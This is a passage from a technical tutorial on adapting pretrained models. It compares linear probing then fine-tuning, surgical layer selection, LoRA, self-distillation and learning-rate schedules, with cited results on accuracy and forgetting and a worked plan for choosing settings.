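|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 24.8 | 0 | 77.9 | 31.0 | 0 | 57.7 |
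| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 | 22.1 | 81.4 | 0.78 | 21.6 | 74.7 |
| LP-FT | 24.8 | 12.0 | 84.6 | 31.0 | 4.7 | 76.8 |

The changes in the features agree with the theory. The accuracies are weaker evidence, since CB has only 57 test items and LP-FT leads there by fewer than two correct answers. Over eight datasets, LP-FT had the highest average accuracy on five and full fine-tuning on two, and all methods tied on the eighth.

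To separate the effect of the head's weight size from that of its accuracy, they multiplied its weights by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Larger weights almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether the head was random or fitted. At the same scaling factor, the fitted head still led to smaller changes than the random one, so both weight size and accuracy seem to contribute.

This is consistent with the two-dimensional example, where a head that started too large did harm, because that example used squared error, for which only one head size is right. With cross-entropy, doubling every score makes the model more confident but doesn't change the predicted category.

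A large head makes the model overconfident. Among groups of RTE predictions with similar confidence, the largest gap between predicted probability and accuracy was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing all scores by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points without changing any predicted category. The agency should make this correction if it uses the model's probabilities, for example to decide which images a person should check.

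### When the fitted head relies on a shortcut

A head can fit the training data well for the wrong reason. If the probe has learned to treat snow as a sign of a hospital, as in the earlier example, LP-FT starts fine-tuning with a head that already makes that mistake.

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested how each method handles such shortcuts. They joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to an image of a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label, but the digit also matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They tested on STL photographs paired with random digits, so a model that relied on the digits would fail. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

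| Training images with a matching digit | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

Fully fine-tuned networks came to rely on the digits, although the pretrained features described the photographs well. Updating the backbone after probing helped when 5% of the images contradicted the digit shortcut, but hurt slightly when 1% or none did. The backbone's gradient passes through the head, so if the head uses only the digit, training does little to improve the photograph features.

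Trivedi and colleagues tried to improve the probe, for instance by training it on features with small disturbances chosen to hinder it, or by averaging several sparse probes. On the images with digits, these changes raised accuracy by at least two points over ordinary LP-FT. On Living-17 and DomainNet, they changed accuracy on shifted images by at most one point.

Their ordinary LP-FT runs also qualify the 2022 results. On Living-17, LP-FT again did far better than full fine-tuning on shifted images, with 82.6% accuracy against 71.7%. On CIFAR-10, where the features had to change most, full fine-tuning did better than LP-FT, with 95.4% against 94.4% on ordinary images and 74.3% against 69.2% on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. Good results with LP-FT also required learning rates as low as 3·10⁻⁷ and freezing the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using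 statistics of the training data.

### When the head is already good

LP-FT corrects a bad starting head, so it should add little when the head is already good. Kumar and colleagues suggested starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning the Right Foundation Models is What you Need*, use such a head when each training image comes with several candidate labels, only one of which is correct. They note that probing and averaging each class's features both work poorly for categories with few images, whereas a head built from class names needs no images. The text-based head is therefore a good choice for the agency's rarest categories.

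A language model normally keeps its pretrained output layer during SFT, so there is no new head to fit. Tomihari and Sato measured their gains on language models used as classifiers, which do have a new head. Similarly, the models in the ImageNet benchmark by Hwang and colleagues started with suitable heads, and LP-FT barely reduced the collapse of the LAION-2B model. If full fine-tuning does damage when it starts from a good head, the agency should look for the cause in the learning rate or the choice of layers.

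### Updating only some layers

So far the agency has trained only on North American images. If it can label a few dozen African ones, it can fine-tune on those, and its choice of layers to update will matter a great deal.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained each network on a large source dataset, fine-tuned it on a small labelled set from the shifted target distribution, and tested it on further target images. In surgical fine-tuning, they updated one group of neighbouring layers and froze the rest. They found that the best group to update depended on the kind of shift, whereas the usual practice is to train the last layers and keep the early ones.

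| Kind of shift | Dataset | No adaptation (%) | All layers (%) | Best single group (%) | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | CIFAR-10-C | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First block |
| | ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First block |
| New subgroups | Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle block |
| | Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle block |
| Changed link between features and labels | CIFAR-Flip | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
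| | Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
| | CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

CIFAR-Flip keeps the images but reverses the numbering of the ten categories. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the label correlates with something irrelevant in the source data, such as a bird's background or a person's gender, but not in the target data. The target sets whose sizes Lee and colleagues state had between 400 and 5,000 images.

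The pattern makes sense if each shift disturbs one stage of the computation. Blur changes the pixels, but the later layers would still work if the early ones produced their usual output. Reversed labels leave the features correct, so only the head needs to change.

A more direct test supports this. Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one part of a trained network and then retrained different parts. When the noise was in the first block, retraining only that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. When the noise was in a later part, retraining everything was within one percentage point of retraining only that part.

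### Hospitals and satellite images

The two real shifts in the study resemble the problems of a hospital network and the mapping agency. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 tissue images from a new hospital for Camelyon17, and on 62 images from Africa, one per category, for FMoW. Both experiments used CLIP's ViT-B/16 and plain SGD. The last two columns show FMoW results with AdamW, first for ViT-B/16 and then for the larger ViT-L/14. All figures are accuracies in percent.

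| Layers updated | Camelyon17, SGD | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Last layer only | 90.1 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

Training the embedding layer, which turns patches of pixels into vectors, worked best for Camelyon17, where hospitals differ mainly in the appearance of their slides. Training the last three blocks worked best for FMoW with SGD, which fits the idea that regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings rather than in the pixels themselves.

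The advantage depends on the optimiser and the model. With AdamW, Camelyon17 accuracy was 96.2% before any adaptation, 96.4% after updating all layers and 96.9% after updating the embedding layer. On FMoW, updating all layers with AdamW lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 12.5 points but gave the larger model its best result. Updating the last three blocks helped in all three FMoW columns, so it is the natural first choice for the agency.

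More target data also reduces the benefit of freezing. On CIFAR-10-C, updating only the first block beat updating the whole network even with one image per category, but the advantage shrank with more images. With plenty of target images, there is enough data to determine which weights should stay as they are.

### Why freezing the head can help

Lee and colleagues proved, for two-layer networks, that the best layer to train can depend on the shift. Suppose every input x becomes Mx for some invertible matrix M, while its label stays the same. Replacing the first layer B with BM⁻¹ undoes the change exactly, because BM⁻¹Mx = Bx. Training only the head can fail if, for example, M reverses the sign of every input and the features pass through ReLU units. Inputs whose features were all positive then have only zero features, so no head can distinguish them. If the inputs stay the same and every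 target is multiplied by a number t, multiplying the head by t solves the problem, but changing only the first layer may not.

Their main theorem shows that updating both layers can be worse than updating one, even though some setting of both layers gives the right solution. To see why, suppose a linear network has one feature, and the correct output is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The source data vary only in the first two inputs, so pretraining ends with a head of 1 and backbone weights of (0.6, 0.8, 0.1), where the 0.1 is left over from random initialisation. The target data also vary in the third input. The agency has two labelled target examples, (1, 0, 0) with output 0.6 and (0, 0, 1) with output 0.5.

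If the head is frozen, training raises the third backbone weight from 0.1 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, and the model is then right on every input. Training both layers makes the head grow along with that weight, to about 1.08, because of the conservation law from the earlier analysis. The model still fits both examples, but for the input (0, 1, 0) it predicts 0.86 instead of the correct 0.8 it predicted before fine-tuning.

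In the theorem, half the target data come from the source distribution and half extend into new directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, updating only the first layer reaches zero error on the target once the number of examples exceeds 10·d·ln(2/δ), where d is the number of new directions. For three new directions and 95% probability, 111 examples are enough, regardless of how many directions the source data cover. If there are fewer examples than source directions, full fine-tuning of a network with one feature never reaches zero error. The proof assumes linear layers and pretraining that solved the source task exactly.

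### Finding the right layers

The surest way to choose which layers to train is to fine-tune each group in a separate run and compare the results on labelled target images, but this multiplies the computation by the number of groups. Lee and colleagues also tried a rule that needs only one run. For each set of weights, it divides the size of the gradient by the size of the weights. It then scales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each set's learning rate by its scaled ratio. On all seven datasets in the table of shifts, the rule matched full fine-tuning or beat it by up to 1.8 points, but it usually did worse than fine-tuning the best single group.

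Small differences between selections of layers can be noise. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a trained classifier's 453 test errors by retraining three of its seven layer groups. One selection removed a net 22 errors in an earlier experiment but only 9 in a standardised rerun. Among all 35 possible selections, the worst added 13 to 20 errors. The choice of layers therefore mattered, but much of the apparent advantage of a carefully chosen selection came from variation between runs. The experiment involved no shifted data, but the same caution applies to the agency because its validation set is small. The agency should compare two or three selections it has reason to expect will work, and repeat each with several seeds.

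### Low-rank changes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can update every layer but restricts the form of the change. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

in place of W, which stays frozen. The rank r is the number of columns of B and rows of A, and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the first prediction is exactly that of the pretrained model.

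A typical weight matrix in a language model with seven billion parameters has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning updates all 16,777,216 of its weights. With r = 16, LoRA trains two thin matrices of 16 × 4,096 weights each, or 131,072 weights in total, less than 1% as many.

The rank limits the number of directions in which the layer's output can change, here 16, but not how far the output can move along them. LoRA can therefore still change a model a lot, especially at a high learning rate.

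LoRA is based on the idea that fine-tuning needs only a simple change to a pretrained network. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), this idea builds on earlier observations that heavily overparameterised models have a low intrinsic dimension. To measure intrinsic dimension, researchers freeze the original weights and train the model only along d random directions, fixed in advance. The smallest d that gives nearly the accuracy of full fine-tuning is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model.

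A low intrinsic dimension would help explain why huge models can learn from tiny datasets without overfitting. Suppose 20 directions are enough, and the model can take one of 16 positions along each. That gives 16²⁰ possible models, however many weights the network has. With 95% probability, the error of any of them on new examples from the same distribution exceeds its training error by at most

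√((20 ln 16 + ln 20) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. For n = 3,000 this is about ten percentage points, whether the network has a million weights or a trillion. With the 131,072 numbers of a single LoRA correction in place of the 20, the formula gives a value far above 100% and guarantees nothing. So intrinsic dimension motivates LoRA, but LoRA with common settings has far too many free parameters for this argument to show that it won't overfit. Nor does the argument cover test data from another distribution.

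In some problems, the missing ability is a small addition to what the network already has. Boursier and Flammarion note that LoRA could solve their toy task, in which a network with 20 correct units has to learn one more. Freezing the old units and training only the new one would be close to LoRA and would leave the old features untouched.

### LoRA and the starting head

LoRA also depends on the head. Tomihari and Sato showed that in a linear network, one epoch of LoRA changes the scores almost as full fine-tuning does, except that the backbone's contribution is multiplied by a constant. The constant depends on the rank and the initial size of LoRA's matrix A. In this approximation, LoRA behaves like full fine-tuning with a different learning rate for the backbone.

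In experiments on CB, the backbone contributed about 20% of the initial change in scores during full fine-tuning but only 0.04% with LoRA, where nearly all of the change came from the new head. This may explain some of LoRA's failures. On a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, LoRA with a new head stayed at 50.9% accuracy, no better than guessing. When the head was first fitted by probing, accuracy reached 94.2%. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, fitting the head first raised LoRA's accuracy from 68.4% to 87.8%. On CB, however, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, or about one answer.

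### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA has a reputation for protecting old abilities but learning less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows this trade-off in BERT, a language model from 2018, which was trained on several language tasks one after another. Full fine-tuning lost 19.9 points on average on the earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6. But full fine-tuning still finished with a higher average accuracy over all tasks, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA, because LoRA learned the tasks less well in the first place.

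A fair comparison should therefore be between models that have learned the same amount. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates, saved the models at several points in training, and plotted what each had learned against what it had forgotten. For GPT-2, every LoRA model had a counterpart from full fine-tuning that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off for Llama-2-7B. Higher LoRA ranks generally improved the trade-off.

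They also explained why earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion. When they compared the methods only at the learning rate that gave each its best score on the new task, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had reported in 2024. But full fine-tuning can do the same at a lower learning rate, so much of the protection against forgetting that seems to come from LoRA's low rank comes from comparing the methods at different strengths of training. The fine-tuning sets in these experiments were large (one had 110,000 programming examples), so the result may not hold for a few hundred examples.

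LoRA did not protect one small model from forgetting. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) describes tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with rank-16 LoRA in the attention layers. "Learned" is the share of previously wrong answers that became right, and "forgotten" is the share of previously right answers that became wrong.

| Questions | Learned, full fine-tuning (%) | Learned, LoRA (%) | Forgotten, full fine-tuning (%) | Forgotten, LoRA (%) |
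|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 24.8 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 27.1 | 27.4 | 46.5 | 50.4 |
| School science (ARC-C) | 32.1 | 32.1 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 31.6 | 31.6 | 19.8 | 19.9 |

Rank-16 and full fine-tuning learned the same amount and forgot roughly the same amount. On the medical questions, the model lost more correct answers than it gained under both methods. Low rank did not help because the new facts and the old ones probably use the same few directions in the weights, and a rank-16 change can disturb those directions as thoroughly as a full one.

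LoRA compares better with other methods that train few parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six of them in twelve settings, including mathematics and programming, and LoRA forgot the least in nine. In one of the other three, a small Qwen setting, the learning rate selected for LoRA was unusually high, and LoRA forgot more than any other method. The learning rate matters at least as much for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that it matters more.

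Training too few parameters can also lose the benefit of pretraining. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tests networks that replace compute-intensive physical simulations, using 1,000 training examples of a shifted problem. Updating only the head and the normalisation layers, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training from scratch. On one shifted problem, freezing all the weights and training small added modules gave an error of 0.0412, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning.

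The restriction can also vary across a network. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combines LoRA with surgical fine-tuning in robot models. The method diagnoses which regions of the network are affected by a change in lighting, objects or instructions, then sets a separate rank for each region and leaves some frozen.

LoRA's clearest advantage for the agency is that it takes less memory and produces a small file that is easy to store and swap. The agency can test whether LoRA also protects accuracy in Africa by running LoRA and full fine-tuning from the same fitted head, at three or more learning rates each, and comparing runs that reach similar accuracy in North America.

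## Choosing the learning rate and the stopping point

Whichever weights the agency trains in the language model that turns site reports into land register entries, it also has to choose a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs. Two runs with different settings can reach almost the same accuracy on the entries, even though one ruins several of the model's other abilities and the other preserves them.

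### Step size and distance

The batch size is the number of examples in each update, so training on N examples for E epochs with batch size b takes about E·N/b updates. If the agency trains on 180 of its 300 reports for two epochs, a batch size of 16 gives 24 updates and a batch size of 64 gives six.

Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the learning rate times the number of updates is a rough limit on how far a weight can move. The two ToolUse runs by Joshi and colleagues compared earlier each took two epochs over 4,046 examples. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, the limit is 0.0051 over about 506 updates. At 5·10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, it is 0.0063 over about 126 updates. Although the limits are similar, the run at 10⁻⁵ scored only 1.03 points lower on ToolUse and kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities.

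The size of the individual steps explains more than the distance does. Rofin and colleagues found that larger steps change a model's activations more for the same fall in the loss. In OLMo-1B, most of this difference arose at the start of fine-tuning, when the activations moved away from their pretrained state fastest. A run of 24 updates probably falls entirely within that phase, so stopping sooner is a poor substitute for lowering the learning rate.

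Step size can matter a lot because many different solutions can fit a small dataset. Rofin and colleagues illustrated this with a diagonal network with 100 inputs. Pretraining had used inputs 23 to 66, and the new task needed inputs 0 to 45. The network fitted the new data almost perfectly with either large or small steps, but large steps erased much of what it had learned about the inputs that only pretraining had used.

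### Training on the model's own text

Another explanation for forgetting is that SFT is off-policy, so the model trains on answers it did not generate. It learns to continue from text it might never have produced, and it is not trained to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy training uses answers the model has just generated. These are already probable under its current weights, so correcting them should take a smaller change.

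Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, designed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) to get this benefit from ordinary example answers. The same model plays a student and a teacher:

1. The student sees only the question x and writes an answer ŷ.
2. The teacher sees the question, the example answer y* and a request to answer in its own words. Its weights are a running average of the student's.
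3. At each word of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's.

The loss is

Σ_t KL( teacher(· | x, y*, ŷ_<t) ‖ student(· | x, ŷ_<t) )

where ŷ_<t is what the student has written before word t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they agree.

Qwen2.5-7B makes a good teacher on ToolUse. It solved 42% of the problems without an example answer and all of them with one. Its behaviour also diverged less from the original model's (0.68) than that of a model trained by SFT (1.26).

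Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on ToolUse, chemistry questions and clinical questions. They measured prior ability as the model's average score on six general tests, which was 65.5% before training.

| New task | Before (%) | SFT, new task (%) | SFT, prior ability (%) | SDFT, new task (%) | SDFT, prior ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
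| ToolUse | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Clinical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

A control experiment supports the on-policy explanation for the higher task accuracy. When the student trained on text written by the same teacher that SDFT uses, it did better on ToolUse than with SFT but worse than with SDFT.

SDFT also taught facts well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on questions about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its pretraining. It answered 89% of new questions fully correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT. Putting the right article in the prompt, without training, did slightly better, at 91% on the new questions and 100% on the indirect ones.

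SDFT suits models that already learn well from their prompt. On the chemistry questions, it trailed SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It also struggled to make fundamental changes to how a model answers, such as teaching it to write out its reasoning.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same view. It treats reasoning as a path through a graph and proves that SFT drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero where they conflict with the new task. In this model, self-distillation changes only a few nodes, so a network can keep learning new tasks without losing the old ones.

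### The comparison after retuning

Shenfeld and colleagues chose every method's settings by its accuracy on the new task. Their grid for SFT had three learning rates, 5·10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 5·10⁻⁵, and three batch sizes, so it included the gentle ToolUse setting that kept most of the prior abilities, but they did not consider forgetting when choosing among the settings.

Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven rates between 5·10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ and a rule that also counts forgetting. They used three new tasks:

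- Science, the same chemistry questions, with 2,674 training examples
- ToolUse, with 4,046
- the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, with 1,501 questions and explanations

They measured nine categories of prior ability: writing code, following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, and refusing harmful requests. They then picked settings in two ways, first by the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in prior ability, and then by the highest gain alone. The table shows the results in points, where "loss" is the average fall over the nine categories.

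| New task | Method | Gain, chosen by sum | Loss, chosen by sum | Gain, chosen by gain alone | Loss, chosen by gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 38.3 | 6.4 |
| ToolUse | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 26.8 | 8.5 |

On Science, the last 2.2 points of gain from SFT came with a 7.1-point drop in prior ability. SDFT had a similar problem there, since choosing by gain alone doubled its loss of prior ability and added 1.3 points of gain.

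On ToolUse, both rules led to the same SFT setting, a learning rate of 2·10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16. This setting outperformed the gentle and aggressive runs on the new task. The grid of Shenfeld and colleagues omits it, with no value between 10⁻⁵ and 5·10⁻⁵. Part of the forgetting that people attribute to SFT may therefore come from coarse grids as well as from the selection rule.

When forgetting was limited to three points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam, compared with 7.3 for SFT. On Science and ToolUse, the two methods were within half a point of each other under the same limit. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe. With a 14-billion-parameter model, SFT was again competitive on Science and ToolUse, but on the bar exam it gained 19.9 points and lost 5.3 to forgetting, while SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0.

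Reinforcement learning is the other on-policy method in the dispute. GRPO, a common version, has the model write several answers to each question, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable. Chen, Razin and colleagues had found that it caused far less forgetting than SFT. Joshi and colleagues reran that comparison with two Llama models, first with the original SFT settings and then with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Each cell gives the gain on the new task and the change in prior ability, in points.

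| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8 billion, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1 billion, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1 billion, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

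Retuning SFT removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. GRPO still did better on both measures for the small model's general knowledge, and it gained more on instructions with the larger model. The comparison somewhat favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues retuned SFT but ran GRPO with only one configuration per case.

### What the retuning leaves open

The retuned runs show that off-policy training does not have to cause severe forgetting, but the source of the text may still matter. SDFT had a wider range of safe learning rates and did better on the bar exam, as one would expect if on-policy training helped.

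Joshi and colleagues did not repeat the tests on new facts, where SDFT's lead was large. They also did not repeat an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out its reasoning, on clinical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its answers about 30% shorter, while SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7%. A lower learning rate might limit the damage from SFT, but that would not explain how SDFT improved the model.

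Even when Joshi and colleagues chose settings based only on the new task, they struggled to reproduce as much SFT forgetting as Shenfeld and colleagues had reported, and they do not know why. They also do not explain why SFT causes forgetting at high learning rates. Most of the drops in performance were on tests with free-form answers, so the model may have lost the knowledge or only the ability to express it.

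All of their training sets had at least 1,501 examples, so the learning rates they found safe may not suit sets of a few hundred. Retuning might also shrink the average loss of 33.2 points that Tang and colleagues measured in 19 fine-tuned models, but those were finished models with fixed settings.

### How low the rate can go

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for small learning rates in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of about 10,100 worked clinical calculations. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5·10⁻⁶ improved average accuracy on new calculations from 53.4% to 55.8%, but lowered the average on general tests from 69.2% to 38.1%. One of the three, Gemma3-4B, did worse on both measures at the higher rate.

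Their explanation is an upper bound on how much the loss on old data can rise:

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here Δ is the improvement on the new task, λ is the effective size of a step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the term with λ, so the bound never falls below k₁Δ. In the experiments, too, low learning rates reduced forgetting but did not always remove it.

They also derived that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of words per training example to which the model assigns low probability. If an example with written reasoning contains 16 such words and a bare label contains one, training on the label allows steps four times as large. When they trained models to classify products from labels alone, a learning rate of 5·10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶. The agency may therefore be able to use a higher rate if it trains on the finished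 entries without explanations.

A learning rate that is mild for one model can damage another. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, a Chinese-language classification task, in 64 updates. At 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate, the model gained 12.0 points on the new task and kept 97.0% of its earlier correct answers on other tasks. At 10⁻⁵, a mild rate for the 7-billion-parameter model of Joshi and colleagues, it lost 2.1 points on the new task and kept only 32.9%. The share it kept fell steadily as the rate rose, but the gain on the new task varied erratically. At 3·10⁻⁷ the gain was 3.3 points, with a standard error of 5.1 over two seeds. The experiment therefore supports low rates but does not identify the best one.

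A model trained at a fixed low rate can also learn too little. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained models on questions about 200 invented authors, whose biographies the models could not already know. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out questions about these authors and the average change, in points, on four general tests.

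| Method | Qwen3-4B, new task | Qwen3-4B, general tests | Llama-3-8B, new task | Llama-3-8B, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | | 52.8 | |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT, fixed small rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

FINCH, their method, changes the learning rate during training. They proved that one update with rate η on a batch with loss L raises the loss on old data by at most

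C₁·η·√L + C₂·η²·L

for constants C₁ and C₂. An update moves the weights by η times the gradient, and the size of the gradient is at most a constant times √L. Batches that the model gets badly wrong are therefore the most dangerous, and with a constant rate they dominate the start of training. FINCH keeps η·√L constant by setting

η = η_base / √L

up to a maximum of 5·10⁻⁵, with L averaged over recent batches. With η_base = 10⁻⁵, the rate is 5·10⁻⁶ at a loss of 4, 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 1 and 2·10⁻⁵ at a loss of 0.25. LP-FT protects an image model in a related way, by reducing the errors before the backbone starts to move.

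The results of Lin and colleagues and of Prashant and colleagues are compatible because their tasks differ. In MedCalc, the models already found most words of the training answers probable, so small steps were enough. The invented author biographies consist largely of facts that are new to the model. Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which Lin and colleagues proposed for higher learning rates, reduces the influence of improbable words on the loss, so it also suits some tasks better than others. On MedCalc at 5·10⁻⁶, it raised the average on general tests from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered accuracy on the calculations by 1.7 points. On the invented author biographies, where the model has to learn the improbable words, it brought Qwen3-4B to only 62.5%. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found its benefits inconsistent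 across models and datasets.

FINCH's advantage over a well-chosen constant rate is less certain. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary SFT only by accuracy on the new task, which made earlier comparisons misleading. Their table has one small rate and none between it and the winning rate. An intermediate rate might have come closer to FINCH, as 2·10⁻⁵ did well on ToolUse.

### Choosing the settings step by step

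The agency can treat the stopping point as one more setting, and choose it together with the learning rate.

1. Split the 300 reports by town into 180 for training, 60 for choosing settings and 60 for the final test.
2. Record the model's scores before training, on the 60 reports and on a few general tests. The three that Joshi and colleagues found sufficient (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) are a reasonable start.
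3. Set a forgetting budget before seeing any results, here an average loss of two points, and a stricter limit for any ability that the agency cannot do without.
4. Train at four rates, each about three times the last, with a batch size of 16. Keep the rate constant after a short warm-up, so that the model saved after one epoch is the same as one from a run planned to last one epoch.
5. Save the model after each of three epochs and record both measures every time.
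6. Discard every saved model that exceeds the budget, and take the one with the largest gain among the rest.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the choice. Before training, the model gets 24 of the 60 entries right, or 40%. Each cell gives the gain on the entries and the change on the general tests, in points.

| Learning rate | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
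| 10⁻⁶ | +3.3 / 0.0 | +5.0 / −0.1 | +8.3 / −0.2 |
| 3·10⁻⁶ | +11.7 / −0.3 | +18.3 / −0.6 | +21.7 / −0.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | +20.0 / −1.1 | +26.7 / −1.7 | +28.3 / −2.4 |
| 3·10⁻⁵ | +25.0 / −4.8 | +30.0 / −7.9 | +28.3 / −9.6 |

The budget leads to a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and two epochs. Choosing by the entries alone would lead to 3·10⁻⁵ and two epochs, which gets two more entries right but loses 6.2 more points on the general tests. Choosing by the sum of the two columns would lead to a third epoch at 10⁻⁵, but only because of a single entry.

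With so few reports, the agency can measure forgetting much more precisely than gain. At 67% accuracy, 60 reports give a standard error of about six points. The three general tests had 1,303 validation questions in the study by Joshi and colleagues, and their average has a standard error of about 1.2 points. When two settings differ by only a few entries, the agency should therefore take the one that forgets less. It should also count the general questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong. In one experiment by Cho and colleagues, the average over four tasks rose by 0.05 points, although 3.56% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

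If the best learning rate is at the edge of the grid, the agency should add another rate beyond it. Training for more epochs at a low rate helps less than raising the rate. Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch improved results on Science a little, but not as much as higher rates did. Smaller batches helped more than the extra epoch, at least at rates below those that caused severe forgetting. A batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task without extra forgetting, probably because it allows more updates.

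They also propose a shorter search, which took four runs per task instead of 21. Using the smallest batch size, it starts with the middle learning rate in the list, then moves to lower rates if the loss exceeds two points and to higher ones otherwise, halving the remaining list each time. It then tries the next larger batch size at the best rate. The search found the best SFT setting on Science and ToolUse. On the bar exam, it found a setting 2.7 points worse than the best on the sum of gain and change.

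The agency should repeat its chosen setting with other random seeds, test it on all nine categories of prior ability, and only then score it on the last 60 reports. It should also score the original model, with examples in the prompt, on the same reports, since prompting causes no forgetting.

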